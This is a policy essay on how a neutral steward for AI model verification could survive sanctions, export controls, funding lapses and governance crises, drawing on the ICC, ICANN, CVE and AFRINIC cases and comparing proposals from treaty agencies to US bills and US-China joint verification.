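A state can get round an international body's immunity by sanctioning its officials, as the United States has done with the International Criminal Court. The court is in The Hague, where its treaty and an agreement with the Netherlands protect it. The United States is not a member and objects to the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis, and in 2025 it imposed sanctions on individual judges and prosecutors. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Allows Quick Wrap-Up of ICC Sanctions Deals* (2025) reports that in August the Treasury gave others a month to finish business with several of them, including the judges Nicolas Guillou and Kimberly Prost,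 provided that payments went into frozen accounts. PolicyRisk's *Treasury Quietly Issued ICC Sanctions Wind-Down License* (2026) names two more people whom the Treasury blocked in December 2025. PolicyRisk's *Sanctions Paused Briefly for Human Rights Groups' Transactions* (2025) describes sanctions on three Palestinian human rights groups that had worked with the court.

The Associated Press reported in May 2025 that the court's chief prosecutor had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court itself. The court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package.

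An AI steward could face the same treatment after giving an important American model a failing evaluation. Without acting against the steward itself, the US government could freeze the lead evaluator's bank account or punish a laboratory for supplying evidence, and leave cloud companies to decide whether to keep serving the steward. Immunity can't prevent this, but the steward can prepare by keeping a second supplier for everything it needs and promising to pay staff who lose their bank accounts.

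### Sites in several countries

Swift used to copy its messages to data centres in the Netherlands and Virginia, so that a failure at one would not stop the service. The US Treasury subpoenaed the Virginia copy. After this became public in 2006, Swift built a site in Switzerland and stopped storing purely European traffic in the United States. In 2010 the EU and the United States signed an agreement that restored American access, with conditions.

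Copying confidential data to another country adds a government that can demand it. But if a signing key is split among sites in three countries, and any two sites can sign together, no single government can produce a signature or block one. ICANN's two sites for the DNS master key are both in the United States, so they protect against an earthquake but not against an order from the US government. A Dutch site and a Belgian site should also count as one, because a single EU regulation can bind both.

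Renting all three sites from the same American cloud company would undo most of the benefit. The 2018 CLOUD Act requires American providers to hand over data they control when a court orders it, even if they store it abroad. Running the work in enclaves might keep the data secret, but the provider could still switch off the machines.

### Leaving nothing to switch off

ICANN refused Ukraine's request to revoke Russian certificates partly because it had no way to revoke them. A steward of AI verification could deliberately give up such powers. It could publish the message format and the checking software, let every regulator run its own copy, and sign one public list that anyone may redistribute. A government that seized the steward's offices could stop new versions, but the old ones would keep working.

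This protects the tools better than it protects the people who make them. In October 2024 the Linux kernel project, which maintains the open-source core of most of the world's servers, removed about a dozen Russian maintainers because of sanctions on Russian companies. Russians could still download and change the code, but those engineers lost their official role in deciding what went into it. If sanctions removed one bloc's engineers from a verification project, that bloc would probably distrust the next version and start its own.

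Some work will always depend on organizations that could refuse to do it. A laboratory has to run the tests, and a chip maker has to certify new chips and fix their firmware. US export rules also apply to the advanced AI chips made in Taiwan, because the factories there use American technology. The steward can't remove these dependencies through its choice of legal seat or software design, so it needs to be able to check chips from more than one country.

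### Export controls on verification tools

American export rules treat verification software and hardware very differently. Published software is mostly exempt, so an American laboratory can post its checking tools online for Chinese regulators to use. Unpublished work must qualify for the 2024 exemption for standards. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* lists three conditions: the release must be for a standards-related activity, the technology must belong to a permitted category, and the standard must be public or intended for publication. The permitted categories include technology not on the export control list and much cryptographic technology. Engineers from Huawei and Intel can therefore draft an attestation format together, ideally with minutes showing that they intend to publish it.

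The exemption also covers "conformity assessment", which means checking whether something meets a standard. The standard must be public, but not everything released while applying it has to be. An American evaluator could therefore probably send a secret test to a Chinese laboratory, as long as the test checked compliance with a published method and contained only permitted technology. Questions about biological weapons might not qualify, since some of that knowledge is export-controlled. Jointly designing a guarantee processor would be harder still, because the engineers could share much of its cryptography but not the controlled designs of the advanced AI chips it has to fit.

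The rules for hardware became stricter on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) restricts chips for overseas data centres that supply large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, added up across linked sites. A few racks for testing Chinese models would stay well below this limit, but a neutral data centre that repeated parts of large Chinese training runs might exceed it.

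The rule also requires a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States and the exporter reports the sale. A Swiss steward would need American permission to put its own test machines in Singapore, while an American cloud company would not. That pushes a neutral steward towards renting from the companies it most needs to be independent of. The Commerce Department is taking comments until January 2027, and governments that want neutral testing sites could ask for an exception.

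One change in the rule helps American developers that want to send the weights of their AI models to an enclave abroad. It removes an export control on model weights, which the department had announced in January 2025 but never enforced, so developers will not need the licence it would have required.

China has its own controls on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses and include some security chips and key-management equipment. In April 2025 it banned exports of these goods to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China suspended the ban for another two months from 10 November, though exporters must still apply for licences. The United States has meanwhile suspended a rule that would extend the Entity List's limits to affiliates of listed companies. The Bureau of Industry and Security's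 *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) gives 10 January 2027 as the end date. Both suspensions end at about the same time, so a steward planning a joint test for the spring cannot yet know which companies it may supply.

A steward that operates in both countries may sometimes be unable to obey the laws of both. A Chinese law of 2021 forbids organisations from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. Another lets Chinese companies sue anyone who carries out discriminatory foreign sanctions against them. A steward with offices in New York and Shanghai could be liable in China if it removed a Chinese laboratory from its list because of American sanctions, and liable in the United States if it kept the laboratory. Two legally separate organisations, one in each country, could each obey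 local law while publishing results in the same format.

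## Paying, reviewing and removing the steward

A steward can fail even if its host government leaves it alone. It may lose its only source of money, or its board may make a bad decision that nobody can overturn. The people who depend on the steward need some control over its funding and its board's decisions. The organizations that run shared internet infrastructure have tried most of the obvious controls, often with poor results.

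### The day the CVE contract nearly lapsed

A hospital's IT staff and a software company can be sure they are discussing the same security flaw because it has a number in a catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). MITRE, an American nonprofit that does research for the government, started the catalogue in 1999 and runs it under a contract with the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security.

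On Tuesday 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that the contract would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity's *Funding Expires for Key Cyber Vulnerability Database* (2025) reports that the website would stay up, but MITRE would add no new flaws after 16 April. Nextgov's *CISA extends MITRE-backed CVE contract hours before its lapse* (2025) reports that CISA extended the contract late that night. CISA later said that there had been no shortage of money, only "a contract administration issue". That may well be true, but a lapse caused by late paperwork would have stopped new entries just as a budget cut would.

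The extension lasted 11 months, and other organisations used the time to prepare for another funding scare. CyberScoop's *CISA reverses course, extends MITRE CVE contract* reports that rivals were forming even as CISA stepped in. Some of CVE's own board members set up a CVE Foundation to look for other funding, and the EU's cybersecurity agency launched its own database. Each precaution is sensible on its own, but together they could bring back the confusion that CVE ended, when one flaw could have several numbers. Such a split would do even more harm to the record of revoked AI signing keys, because that record has to be the same everywhere.

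CSO's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reports that CVE's board heard in January 2026 that there would be "no funding cliff in March", and that the programme now seems to have a protected place in CISA's budget. But MITRE has refused to show the new contract even to a board member who asked repeatedly. The board only advises, and MITRE makes the final decisions. Some Europeans remain uneasy, and there has been talk of amending an EU law to refer to European flaw numbers rather than CVE's.

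Congress has considered a more permanent solution. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Planned NDAA amendment would codify CISA’s role in cyber vulnerability program*, reported in June that supporters wanted to add it to the annual defence bill. According to Tod Beardsley, a CVE board member writing for runZero (2026), CVE's money would no longer expire at the end of each year, and foreign governments could contribute. In return, CISA would formally run the programme, and its director would appoint the rotating members of a new 15-seat board but could remove them only for cause. Beardsley likes that the board could give MITRE orders, but worries that overt American control would drive other countries to build their own catalogues.

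The amendment had not reached a vote when Beardsley wrote in July, and the Senate's bill did not mention CVE. In August, CISA officials warned against rules so rigid that the programme could not adapt (DiMolfetta, 2026, *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress*).

### What each source of money costs

ICANN is much less exposed to a lapsed contract, because most of its income comes from small fees on domain names. But Verisign, which runs .com, pays roughly a third of the total. In 2020 ICANN agreed to let Verisign raise .com prices, which the US government had already allowed, and Verisign agreed to give ICANN $20 million over five years for security work. ICANN may have judged the prices on their merits, but the payment made that hard to believe. An AI steward funded by developers' fees would depend in the same way on the few largest developers, which are the companies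 it would most need to be able to fail in a verification check.

A levy on AI chips would spread the cost more widely. The funds that compensate oil spill victims raise money in a similar way, billing any company that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of oil by sea in a member state in a year. They rely on governments to report which companies those are, and some governments don't. A chip levy would have the same weakness. It would also make the steward depend on the handful of countries where chip makers and large data centres are located.

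Dues from member states make the steward depend on whoever pays most. When UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the United States to stop paying its dues, which were 22 per cent of the budget. UNESCO survived, but every other UN agency could see that it would lose American funding if it held a similar vote with the same result.

An endowment gives the steward the most independence once donors have funded it. If the steward spends 4 per cent of the fund each year, an annual budget of $20 million needs $500 million up front, and the donors will want a say in the charter. The same independence also means that a badly run steward can ignore complaints for a long time.

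Dues from many states seem the least bad way to fund an AI steward, provided that no state pays too large a share. The steward can judge this by how long its reserve would last if the largest payer left. A reserve of one year's spending would last five years (1 ÷ 0.2) if the steward lost a state that paid 20 per cent of its budget, but only one year if it lost a sole funder, as CISA is for CVE. Developers could still pay for their own evaluations through a common fund, like the one that paid the pollution auditors in Gujarat.

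### Winning a review against ICANN

Anyone harmed by an ICANN decision can ask for an independent review, usually by three arbitrators. The arbitrators decide whether ICANN broke its own bylaws, but not who should get a disputed domain. Until 2016, ICANN maintained that the arbitrators' decisions were only advice, but reforms that year made them binding.

| Domain | Review filed | Decision | What happened afterwards |
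|---|---|---|---|
| .xxx | June 2008 | February 2010 | ICANN approved the domain in 2011 |
| .africa | October 2013 | July 2015 | ICANN evaluated the application again and rejected it |
| .amazon | March 2016 | July 2017 | ICANN let the application proceed in 2019 |
| .web | November 2018 | May 2021 | The board ruled against the complainant in 2023, and a second review followed |

The complainant won all four reviews, at least in part. In the .xxx case, the arbitrators and their administration cost nearly $500,000, excluding both sides' legal fees. Few laboratories could afford that, and fewer could wait 16 to 30 months for a decision while off the list of accepted evaluators.

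In the .africa case, Sophia Bekele's company, DotConnectAfrica, competed for the domain with a South African registry that had the African Union's support. ICANN's committee of governments objected to DotConnectAfrica's application in 2013, and the board accepted the objection. The arbitrators found that the board should have looked into the committee's reasons, and said the application should continue. The application continued, but in 2016 ICANN's evaluators found that the company lacked the required support of 60 per cent of African governments. The South African registry got the domain in 2017.

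DotConnectAfrica also sued, which could have brought a stronger remedy than the review. A California court ruled in 2019 that it could not sue, because it had won the review by telling the arbitrators that its application terms barred it from going to court and that the review was therefore its only remedy.

Amazon, the retailer, did better in arbitration. ICANN had rejected its application in 2014 after Brazil and Peru objected to a company controlling the name of the river and its region. The arbitrators found that the board had deferred to the governments without exercising its own judgement, and told it to reconsider "promptly". The board took 22 months, most of it spent on talks with the eight countries of the Amazon region.

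Amazon and DotConnectAfrica both won their cases, and each got a new decision from the body that had just lost. This helped Amazon a lot, because it had no rival applicant and could wait. It helped DotConnectAfrica very little, because it may never have had the necessary support.

ICANN's board has also tried to make it easier to exclude disputes from review. When the community agreed to exclude those over a new grants programme, the board proposed wording that would have made other exclusions easier too. Domain Incite reports that every community group except the one for individual internet users objected, and the board backed down.

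### The community's powers over ICANN

The bylaws that ICANN (2016) adopted for the handover let five groups act together against the board. The groups represent generic domains such as .com, national domains, the regional address registries, governments and individual users. They form an association under California law, so they can go to court if the board ignores them.

| Power | Support needed |
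|---|---|
| Approve a change to a fundamental bylaw, or the sale of nearly all ICANN's assets | 3 of 5 groups |
| Reject a change to an ordinary bylaw | 3 of 5 groups |
| Reject a budget or strategic plan | 4 of 5 groups |
| Remove a director chosen by the nominating committee | 3 of 5 groups |
| Remove a director chosen by one of the groups | Three quarters of that group |
| Dismiss the whole board | 4 of 5 groups |
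| Reject a board decision on reviewing or replacing PTI | 4 of 5 groups |

The action fails if more than one group objects, except when a group removes its own director. Any two groups can therefore protect the board, and where four must agree, two can block the action just by not replying. The governments' committee works by consensus and often cannot reach one. The other four groups must then all agree to reject a budget. If they do, ICANN runs on a caretaker budget, so a rejection doesn't shut it down.

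Replacing PTI, which keeps the root zone's records, is harder still. After a review recommends it, the councils for generic and national domains must each vote by a large majority to set up a working group, and later to accept its plan. ICANN's board must approve each step, even though PTI is an ICANN affiliate. The community has never started this process and has had no good reason to.

The groups have used their power to approve changes, starting with a 2017 amendment that moved complaints about the board's decisions to a different board committee. Digital Watch's *Empowered community’s cross community forum on proposed fundamental bylaws amendments* describes the public discussion required beforehand. No director is known to have lost a seat under the removal powers. According to GNSO's *Bylaws Drafting Team Final Report* (2016), the generic domains group initially could not agree on whether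 all its members should vote on removing one of its directors, or only the half that had chosen the director.

On 3 May 2026 the board approved a bylaw change to pause some of the regular reviews of ICANN's performance, according to the Number Resource Organization's *Follow-up Notice to the RIR Community* (2026). The users' group petitioned to reject the change, arguing that it would formalise long delays in the checks on ICANN. It had seven days to win the support of one of the four other groups, and asked them all. BTW Media's *The Empowered Community That Is Not a Member* describes the need for a second supporter as decisive, which suggests that the petition went no further.

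Unused powers can still restrain a board, but a director can reasonably assume that only a scandal would bring four groups together to use them.

### The attempt to sell .org

In November 2019, a scandal arose that none of these powers covered. The Internet Society, the nonprofit that supports the IETF, announced that it would sell Public Interest Registry, the subsidiary that runs .org, to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm. The price was $1.135 billion. The registry's surplus provided most of the Internet Society's income, and the society wanted to replace that income with an endowment that did not depend on one business.

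About ten million .org names were in use, many by charities. Four months earlier, ICANN had removed the limit on .org price increases, despite thousands of objections. Ethos's advisers included Fadi Chehadé, a former ICANN chief executive. The registry would have become a for-profit company with $360 million of new debt, and raising .org prices would have been the easiest way to repay it.

The Internet Society's board had agreed to the sale in private, without a vote by the society's members or .org users. But the registry's contract required ICANN's consent to a change of control. Campaigners collected tens of thousands of signatures and protested outside ICANN's offices in Los Angeles, and members of Congress wrote letters. Ethos offered to limit price rises to an average of 10 per cent a year for eight years and to set up a council to protect free speech on .org sites. Critics pointed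 out that rises of 10 per cent a year would more than double the price over the eight years.

Xavier Becerra, California's attorney general, supervised the state's charities, including ICANN. In January 2020 he asked for documents, and on 15 April he urged ICANN to refuse the sale, citing the debt and how little anyone knew about the buyer's backers. ICANN's board refused on 30 April, so the Internet Society kept the registry. The board objected mainly to the debt and to the new owner having to serve investors instead of the public.

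ICANN formally stopped the sale, but it is unclear whether it would have done so without Attorney General Becerra. In the early weeks ICANN had described its role as narrow, and his letter arrived while the board was still deciding. American authority over ICANN protected users around the world in this case, which is a fair argument against making a steward immune from every court and regulator. But those users were lucky that the attorney general's view of the public interest matched theirs.

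### AFRINIC's years without a board

AFRINIC, a nonprofit company in Mauritius, is one of five regional registries that hand out internet addresses and record who may use them. It covers Africa and the Indian Ocean region. Between 2013 and 2016 it issued 6,291,456 addresses to Cloud Innovation, a Seychelles company owned by the businessman Lu Heng. Addresses later became scarce. At $20 each, Cloud Innovation's would be worth about $126 million, many times AFRINIC's yearly income.

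AFRINIC tried to take the addresses back in 2021, arguing that Cloud Innovation was not using them as it had said it would. Cloud Innovation denied breaking any rule and got a court order blocking the recovery. It also got an order freezing AFRINIC's bank account before the court had decided its claim. ISPA, a South African association of internet providers, blames Cloud Innovation for much of the damage, but its *AFRINIC crisis meeting presentation* (2025) also calls AFRINIC's decision to pursue the company a "big mistake". At the time, AFRINIC was still dealing with an insider's theft of about four million other addresses.

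Lawsuits then blocked the elections that AFRINIC needed to fill empty board seats. Once the board had too few members for a quorum, a court ruled that it could make no decisions, so it could not appoint a chief executive. In September 2023 a court put AFRINIC under a receiver, who was to hold an election within six months, but another lawsuit prevented it.

A second receiver finally opened the voting in June 2025, but annulled the election within days over allegations of fraud. ICANN and the Mauritian government were among those who had objected, according to ISPA (2025). Control of the company was also in dispute. Internet Governance Project's *Has the Supreme Court of Mauritius Resolved AFRINIC’s Governance Turmoil* (2025) reports that somebody had, without proper authorisation, added Cloud Innovation to the official company records that April as a "registered member". Under AFRINIC's rules,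 that status normally belongs to its directors, and paying fees is not enough for an address holder to get it.

In July 2025 Cloud Innovation called for the court to dissolve AFRINIC, saying this was the only way to protect the networks that relied on it. AFRINIC's members elected a board that September, but the receivership continued. In October the receiver asked the court to release him (AFRINIC), but Cloud Innovation opposed this and wanted a second receiver. The board still needed the receiver's consent when it chose Mike Silber, a South African lawyer and former ICANN director, as chief executive from January 2027 (Domain Brief, *AFRINIC bekommt zum Januar wieder einen Geschäftsführer*, 2026).

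AFRINIC could still be dissolved. CircleID's *The Cavalry Has Finally Arrived* reports that the Supreme Court of Mauritius let ICANN join the case in May 2026. CircleID's *The February Case That Could End Africa's Internet Registry* says a judge told its writer that the petition should return to court in February 2027, although no published order gives a date. Cloud Innovation's membership is also still disputed. The company relies on a court order from June 2025 and an official extract of 28 October 2026 that lists it as a member, while the receiver wants the entry removed (Williams (2026), in *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*).

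AFRINIC's daily work held up surprisingly well throughout all this. Its staff kept the services running for more than three years without a chief executive or a working board, and AFRINIC recorded a surplus for 2025. In November 2026 it held a public policy meeting in Cape Town (Tredger, 2026, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*). A steward that mostly maintains a list can apparently survive a long time without anyone in charge, but one that has to rule on disputed laboratories and stolen keys could not.

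Dissolving AFRINIC would be much worse than paralysis. AFRINIC holds one of the five trust anchors that networks use to check who may announce which addresses, and a liquidator, whose usual job is to pay creditors, would take control of that anchor. ICANN's 2001 policy on regional registries covers how to create a registry but not how to replace one that fails. The registries have been drafting new rules that cover both.

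### Clauses for an AI steward's charter

Most of these failures suggest a fairly simple rule.

| What went wrong | Clause |
|---|---|
| CVE depended on one agency's paperwork | No payer provides more than a fifth of the budget, and the steward keeps a year's spending in reserve |
| CVE's board cannot see the contract | The steward publishes every funding agreement |
| ICANN took 22 months to act on a ruling | Arbitrators rule within 90 days and can restore a laboratory to the list themselves |
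| Two silent groups can save ICANN's budget | Members who do not vote do not count towards the total |
| The Internet Society agreed to sell .org in private | The steward cannot sell or borrow against its role, keys or records |
| AFRINIC's board lost its quorum | Directors stay until others replace them, and an outside body runs any overdue election |
| A claimant froze AFRINIC's bank account | Courts cannot freeze the money for salaries and operations, and the reserve sits in banks in two countries |

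The last clause needs a treaty or a special law in the host country, because a charter cannot bind a court. The clause is only fair if the steward accepts binding arbitration, because a laboratory that was wrongly removed would otherwise have no way to challenge the decision. Arbitrators may sometimes reinstate a bad laboratory, but regulators could still reject its reports.

The charter also has to say how a successor would take over. ICANN requires the companies that run generic domains to deposit a copy of their data with an independent agent every day, and it keeps emergency operators on contract. An emergency operator can step in after lookups fail for as little as four hours in a week. One took over .wed in December 2017, when the company behind the domain could no longer run it. In 2016, ICANN transferred the IANA name and web address to a trust that serves the IETF, so a new IANA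 operator could use them from its first day.

The steward's public records are easy to hand over because anyone can already have a copy, but secret test questions and unpublished reports are harder. The steward could deposit this confidential material in encrypted form in several countries and split the decryption key among the members' key holders, so that no single depository could read it. The charter should state that the steward holds the material in trust and does not own it, so that a liquidator cannot sell it.

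Signing keys should not change hands, because a dismissed steward could keep a copy. Suppose nine key holders in three blocs each have their own key, and they sign a 30-day certificate for the key the steward uses day to day. To dismiss the steward, they stop renewing the certificate and sign one for a successor's new key. Relying parties already trust the nine holders, so they don't need to install anything.

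If renewing the steward required seven holders to sign, any one bloc could dismiss the steward by refusing, and would probably threaten to whenever a decision went against that bloc. If renewal required five, two blocs could keep the steward over the third's objection, but they could also replace it with one that favored them. The members could prevent this by approving two or three caretakers in advance, with seven signatures. Five holders could then appoint a caretaker from that list at any time, but a permanent successor would again need seven. If one bloc vetoed every candidate, the caretaker would stay on. It could keep the records current and run tests under the existing rules, but could not change the rules.

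To learn the job, each caretaker should also restore the deposited data and sign a test list at least once a year, while the steward's staff are still there to explain what is missing.

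## Proposals for who should be the steward

A charter can prevent many problems, but somebody still has to found and staff the organisation. People have proposed at least seven kinds of steward for AI, from a treaty agency with its own inspectors to a federation in which each country does its own checking. The proposals were mostly meant to make AI safer or slow an AI race, and they cover who should test models in more detail than who should hold signing keys.

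### A treaty agency with inspectors

In May 2023, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that the most powerful AI projects would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Such an AI agency could inspect systems, require audits and restrict deployment, so it would perform nearly all of the six functions itself.

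Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at MIRI, propose a stricter version in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits the scale of AI training and stops dangerous research. The coalition would track AI chips to verify compliance. They think this could work with today's technology but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

A treaty can oblige a state to let inspectors into a data centre even if the developer objects, which no other candidate can do.

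The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) cannot itself punish a state that breaks the rules. It can refer a breach to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto. Most leading AI developers are in those two countries, so the Council would probably not act on a finding against either. Things can go badly even when the state has no veto, as they did with Iran. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and within weeks Iran had suspended its cooperation with the inspectors.

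*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes a lighter treaty body that would certify countries instead of companies. It would set minimum standards and check whether each country's regulator enforces them, much as ICAO does in aviation. Members would ban imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The body would not need to hold model weights or secret tests, so there would be little to steal. A country that protected a dishonest developer would lose trade.

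The threat of an import ban is hard to believe when the country is large. Few governments would stop importing everything made with American AI because one US regulator was too lenient. The Financial Action Task Force, one of the proposal's models, lists countries with weak controls on money laundering, which makes banks wary of customers there. In 2016 it gave the United States its lowest rating for transparency about who owns companies, but it never listed the country.

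### National institutes or a nonprofit

The network of national AI institutes already exists. Its members employ people who can test frontier models, and they have run joint tests. Their governments, which planned the network in Seoul in May 2024, wanted the institutes' technical work to be compatible. If the network were the steward, the institutes would write the protocol jointly, and each would keep its own tests, keys and budget. The main weaknesses are that the institutes work for governments that want their own developers to succeed, and that China is not a member.

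A nonprofit could include more countries. Gary Marcus and Anka Reuel called in *The Economist* in April 2023 for a "global, neutral, non-profit" agency for AI, with support from governments, companies and civil society. A nonprofit modelled on ICANN would maintain the protocol, the list of evaluators and the record of revoked keys, and leave the testing to laboratories. It could start within months, because no country would have to ratify a treaty.

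A nonprofit steward would lack the leverage that the DNS root gives ICANN. Developers could do without its certificate unless large markets required it, and the governments that control access to those markets would then have most of the influence.

### An American regulator that developers pay for

On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). American brokers fund FINRA, which oversees them under a government agency's supervision. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, developers would submit models up to thirty days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required for releasing a model in the United States.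 Three days after Hassabis published his proposal, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar one.

Developers have the money and most of the expertise, and a body they funded would put both to use quickly. The article, whose authors include former senior AI officials at the NSA and NIST, raises serious objections. The body would have the same conflict of interest as credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies they rated. Its early access to every frontier model would also make it a prime target for spies. Public governors may not keep it independent, since even at FINRA, where they outnumber industry governors, their interests can drift towards the industry's over time.

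The Council on Foreign Relations article proposes splitting the work into three parts. Only money from outside the industry would fund the definitions of "safe" and "tested". Developers could fund shared testing tools, perhaps through MLCommons, and evaluation would be separate from both. This division is sensible because a developer gains much less from influencing test software than from influencing the standard for passing. But it does not solve the problem of acceptance abroad. According to the article, American allies are likely to be reluctant to accept an industry-funded American body as the judge of international standards, and China would presumably object more strongly.

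### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditing firms, collect a fee from developers who opt in, and assign an auditor to each job. Developers would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose their auditors. The Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that this could make auditors more honest.

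The memo favors private auditors partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A clearinghouse under government oversight would have some of the same weakness, since whoever controls it controls the assignments. The opt-in fee is a bigger problem, because the developers with the most to hide would not opt in unless a law or their customers made them.

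The clearinghouse and the FINRA-style body also face a shared practical difficulty, because the evaluation and audit methods they need may not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), which comments on OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, objects that the blueprint's severe-risk evaluations and outside audits rely on methods that "do not yet exist". Accrediting auditors would do little to ensure competent audits if nobody can say what a competent audit involves.

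### What the bills in Congress would allow

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three serious proposals on frontier AI that Congress had by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they differ on who would do the testing.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | What the government could do |
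|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act | Government staff working inside the companies | Set safety standards, block a release and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Refuse approval, which a model would need before release |
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | Block dangerous models, but set no binding federal safety standards |

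The SAFE AI Act would leave the least room for a clearinghouse or an industry body, because civil servants would do the tests. The other two proposals rely on licensed private organisations. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, since revised, a new under secretary of commerce would license and oversee these organisations and would have 180 days to write the rules, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). An earlier draft would have given the licensing role and $100 million a year for three years to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI institute, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. The July bill also told Congress's auditors to report each year on whether the verification organisations were still independent of the developers (see the blog post *Congress moves at tech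 pace*), a clause that any steward would do well to copy.

All three proposals would therefore give the Commerce Department a large say in who tests American models. The department also runs US export controls and promotes American technology abroad. Britain's institute might well get permission to take part, but a Chinese laboratory almost certainly would not.

The SAFE AI Act could still help with an international agreement, because it would let CAISI require companies to stay within limits on the growth of their models' capabilities or on the resources used to develop them. An agreement with China to slow AI development would require a similar power in American law, since a government can hardly promise limits it cannot impose. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately.

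None of the proposals overrides stronger state laws. Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling", so California could set up its own list of evaluators and perhaps accept foreign ones. A weaker federal law is also possible. In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are now.

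Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### A joint arrangement between the United States and China

American legislation cannot produce evaluators that Beijing trusts. The alternative is for the United States and China to build the verification tools together, with each country keeping its own keys and tests and paying its own costs. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that a pact can work without trust if it has shared warning signs and enforceable brakes, because holding back makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too.

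There is a good precedent for joint verification tools. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the US government doubted that it could measure Soviet explosions accurately enough to verify compliance. In 1988 scientists from each country used their own instruments to measure an explosion at the other's test site. The two governments then agreed on detailed rules for measuring, and the treaty came into force in 1990.

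*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for joint research. The criteria are whether working together on a subject could advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give one side a chance to do harm.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, published on 24 November 2026) examines how to turn broad goals into specific claims that somebody can check. The paper has American, Chinese and European authors, which is some evidence that cross-border work on verification is possible. It discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

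The approaches would put different demands on a steward. Oversight relies on people such as inspectors and auditors, so the two countries would have to agree on whom to admit and who settles disputes. Proof relies more on mathematics. Lawfare describes cryptographic methods that would let one country check that the other ran agreed code on its private data, without seeing the data. These methods would do much of the evaluators' work, but somebody would still have to write the code and confirm that the data is genuine. Infrastructure relies on the chips and data centres, and the main worry becomes the makers' root keys.

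*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) aims to reduce that last worry by fingerprinting the data going into and out of an AI cluster without needing a processor that both sides trust. The fingerprints provide only raw evidence of how somebody used the machines, so a further check has to establish whether that use broke the rules.

Shih and colleagues acknowledge that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that practical arrangements need more research, testing, and talks with governments and industry. The larger political problem is that two countries would decide for everyone. Third countries would have to trust that the two had not agreed to overlook each other's most profitable models. Argentina and Brazil dealt with a similar worry in 1991, when they set up a joint agency in which each country's inspectors check the other's nuclear sites. They also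 let the IAEA inspect, so other countries did not have to rely on the two neighbours alone.

### What the autumn dialogue contains

The official talks are much less ambitious. Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start a dialogue between their governments on AI. *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* describes this as the promised end of a two-year freeze. The presidents met in Washington in September but reached no formal AI agreement, according to *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026).

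ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the accounts each government published of what they had agreed. The two texts match almost word for word, except that the White House writes "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text has "AI". Both announce talks on risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

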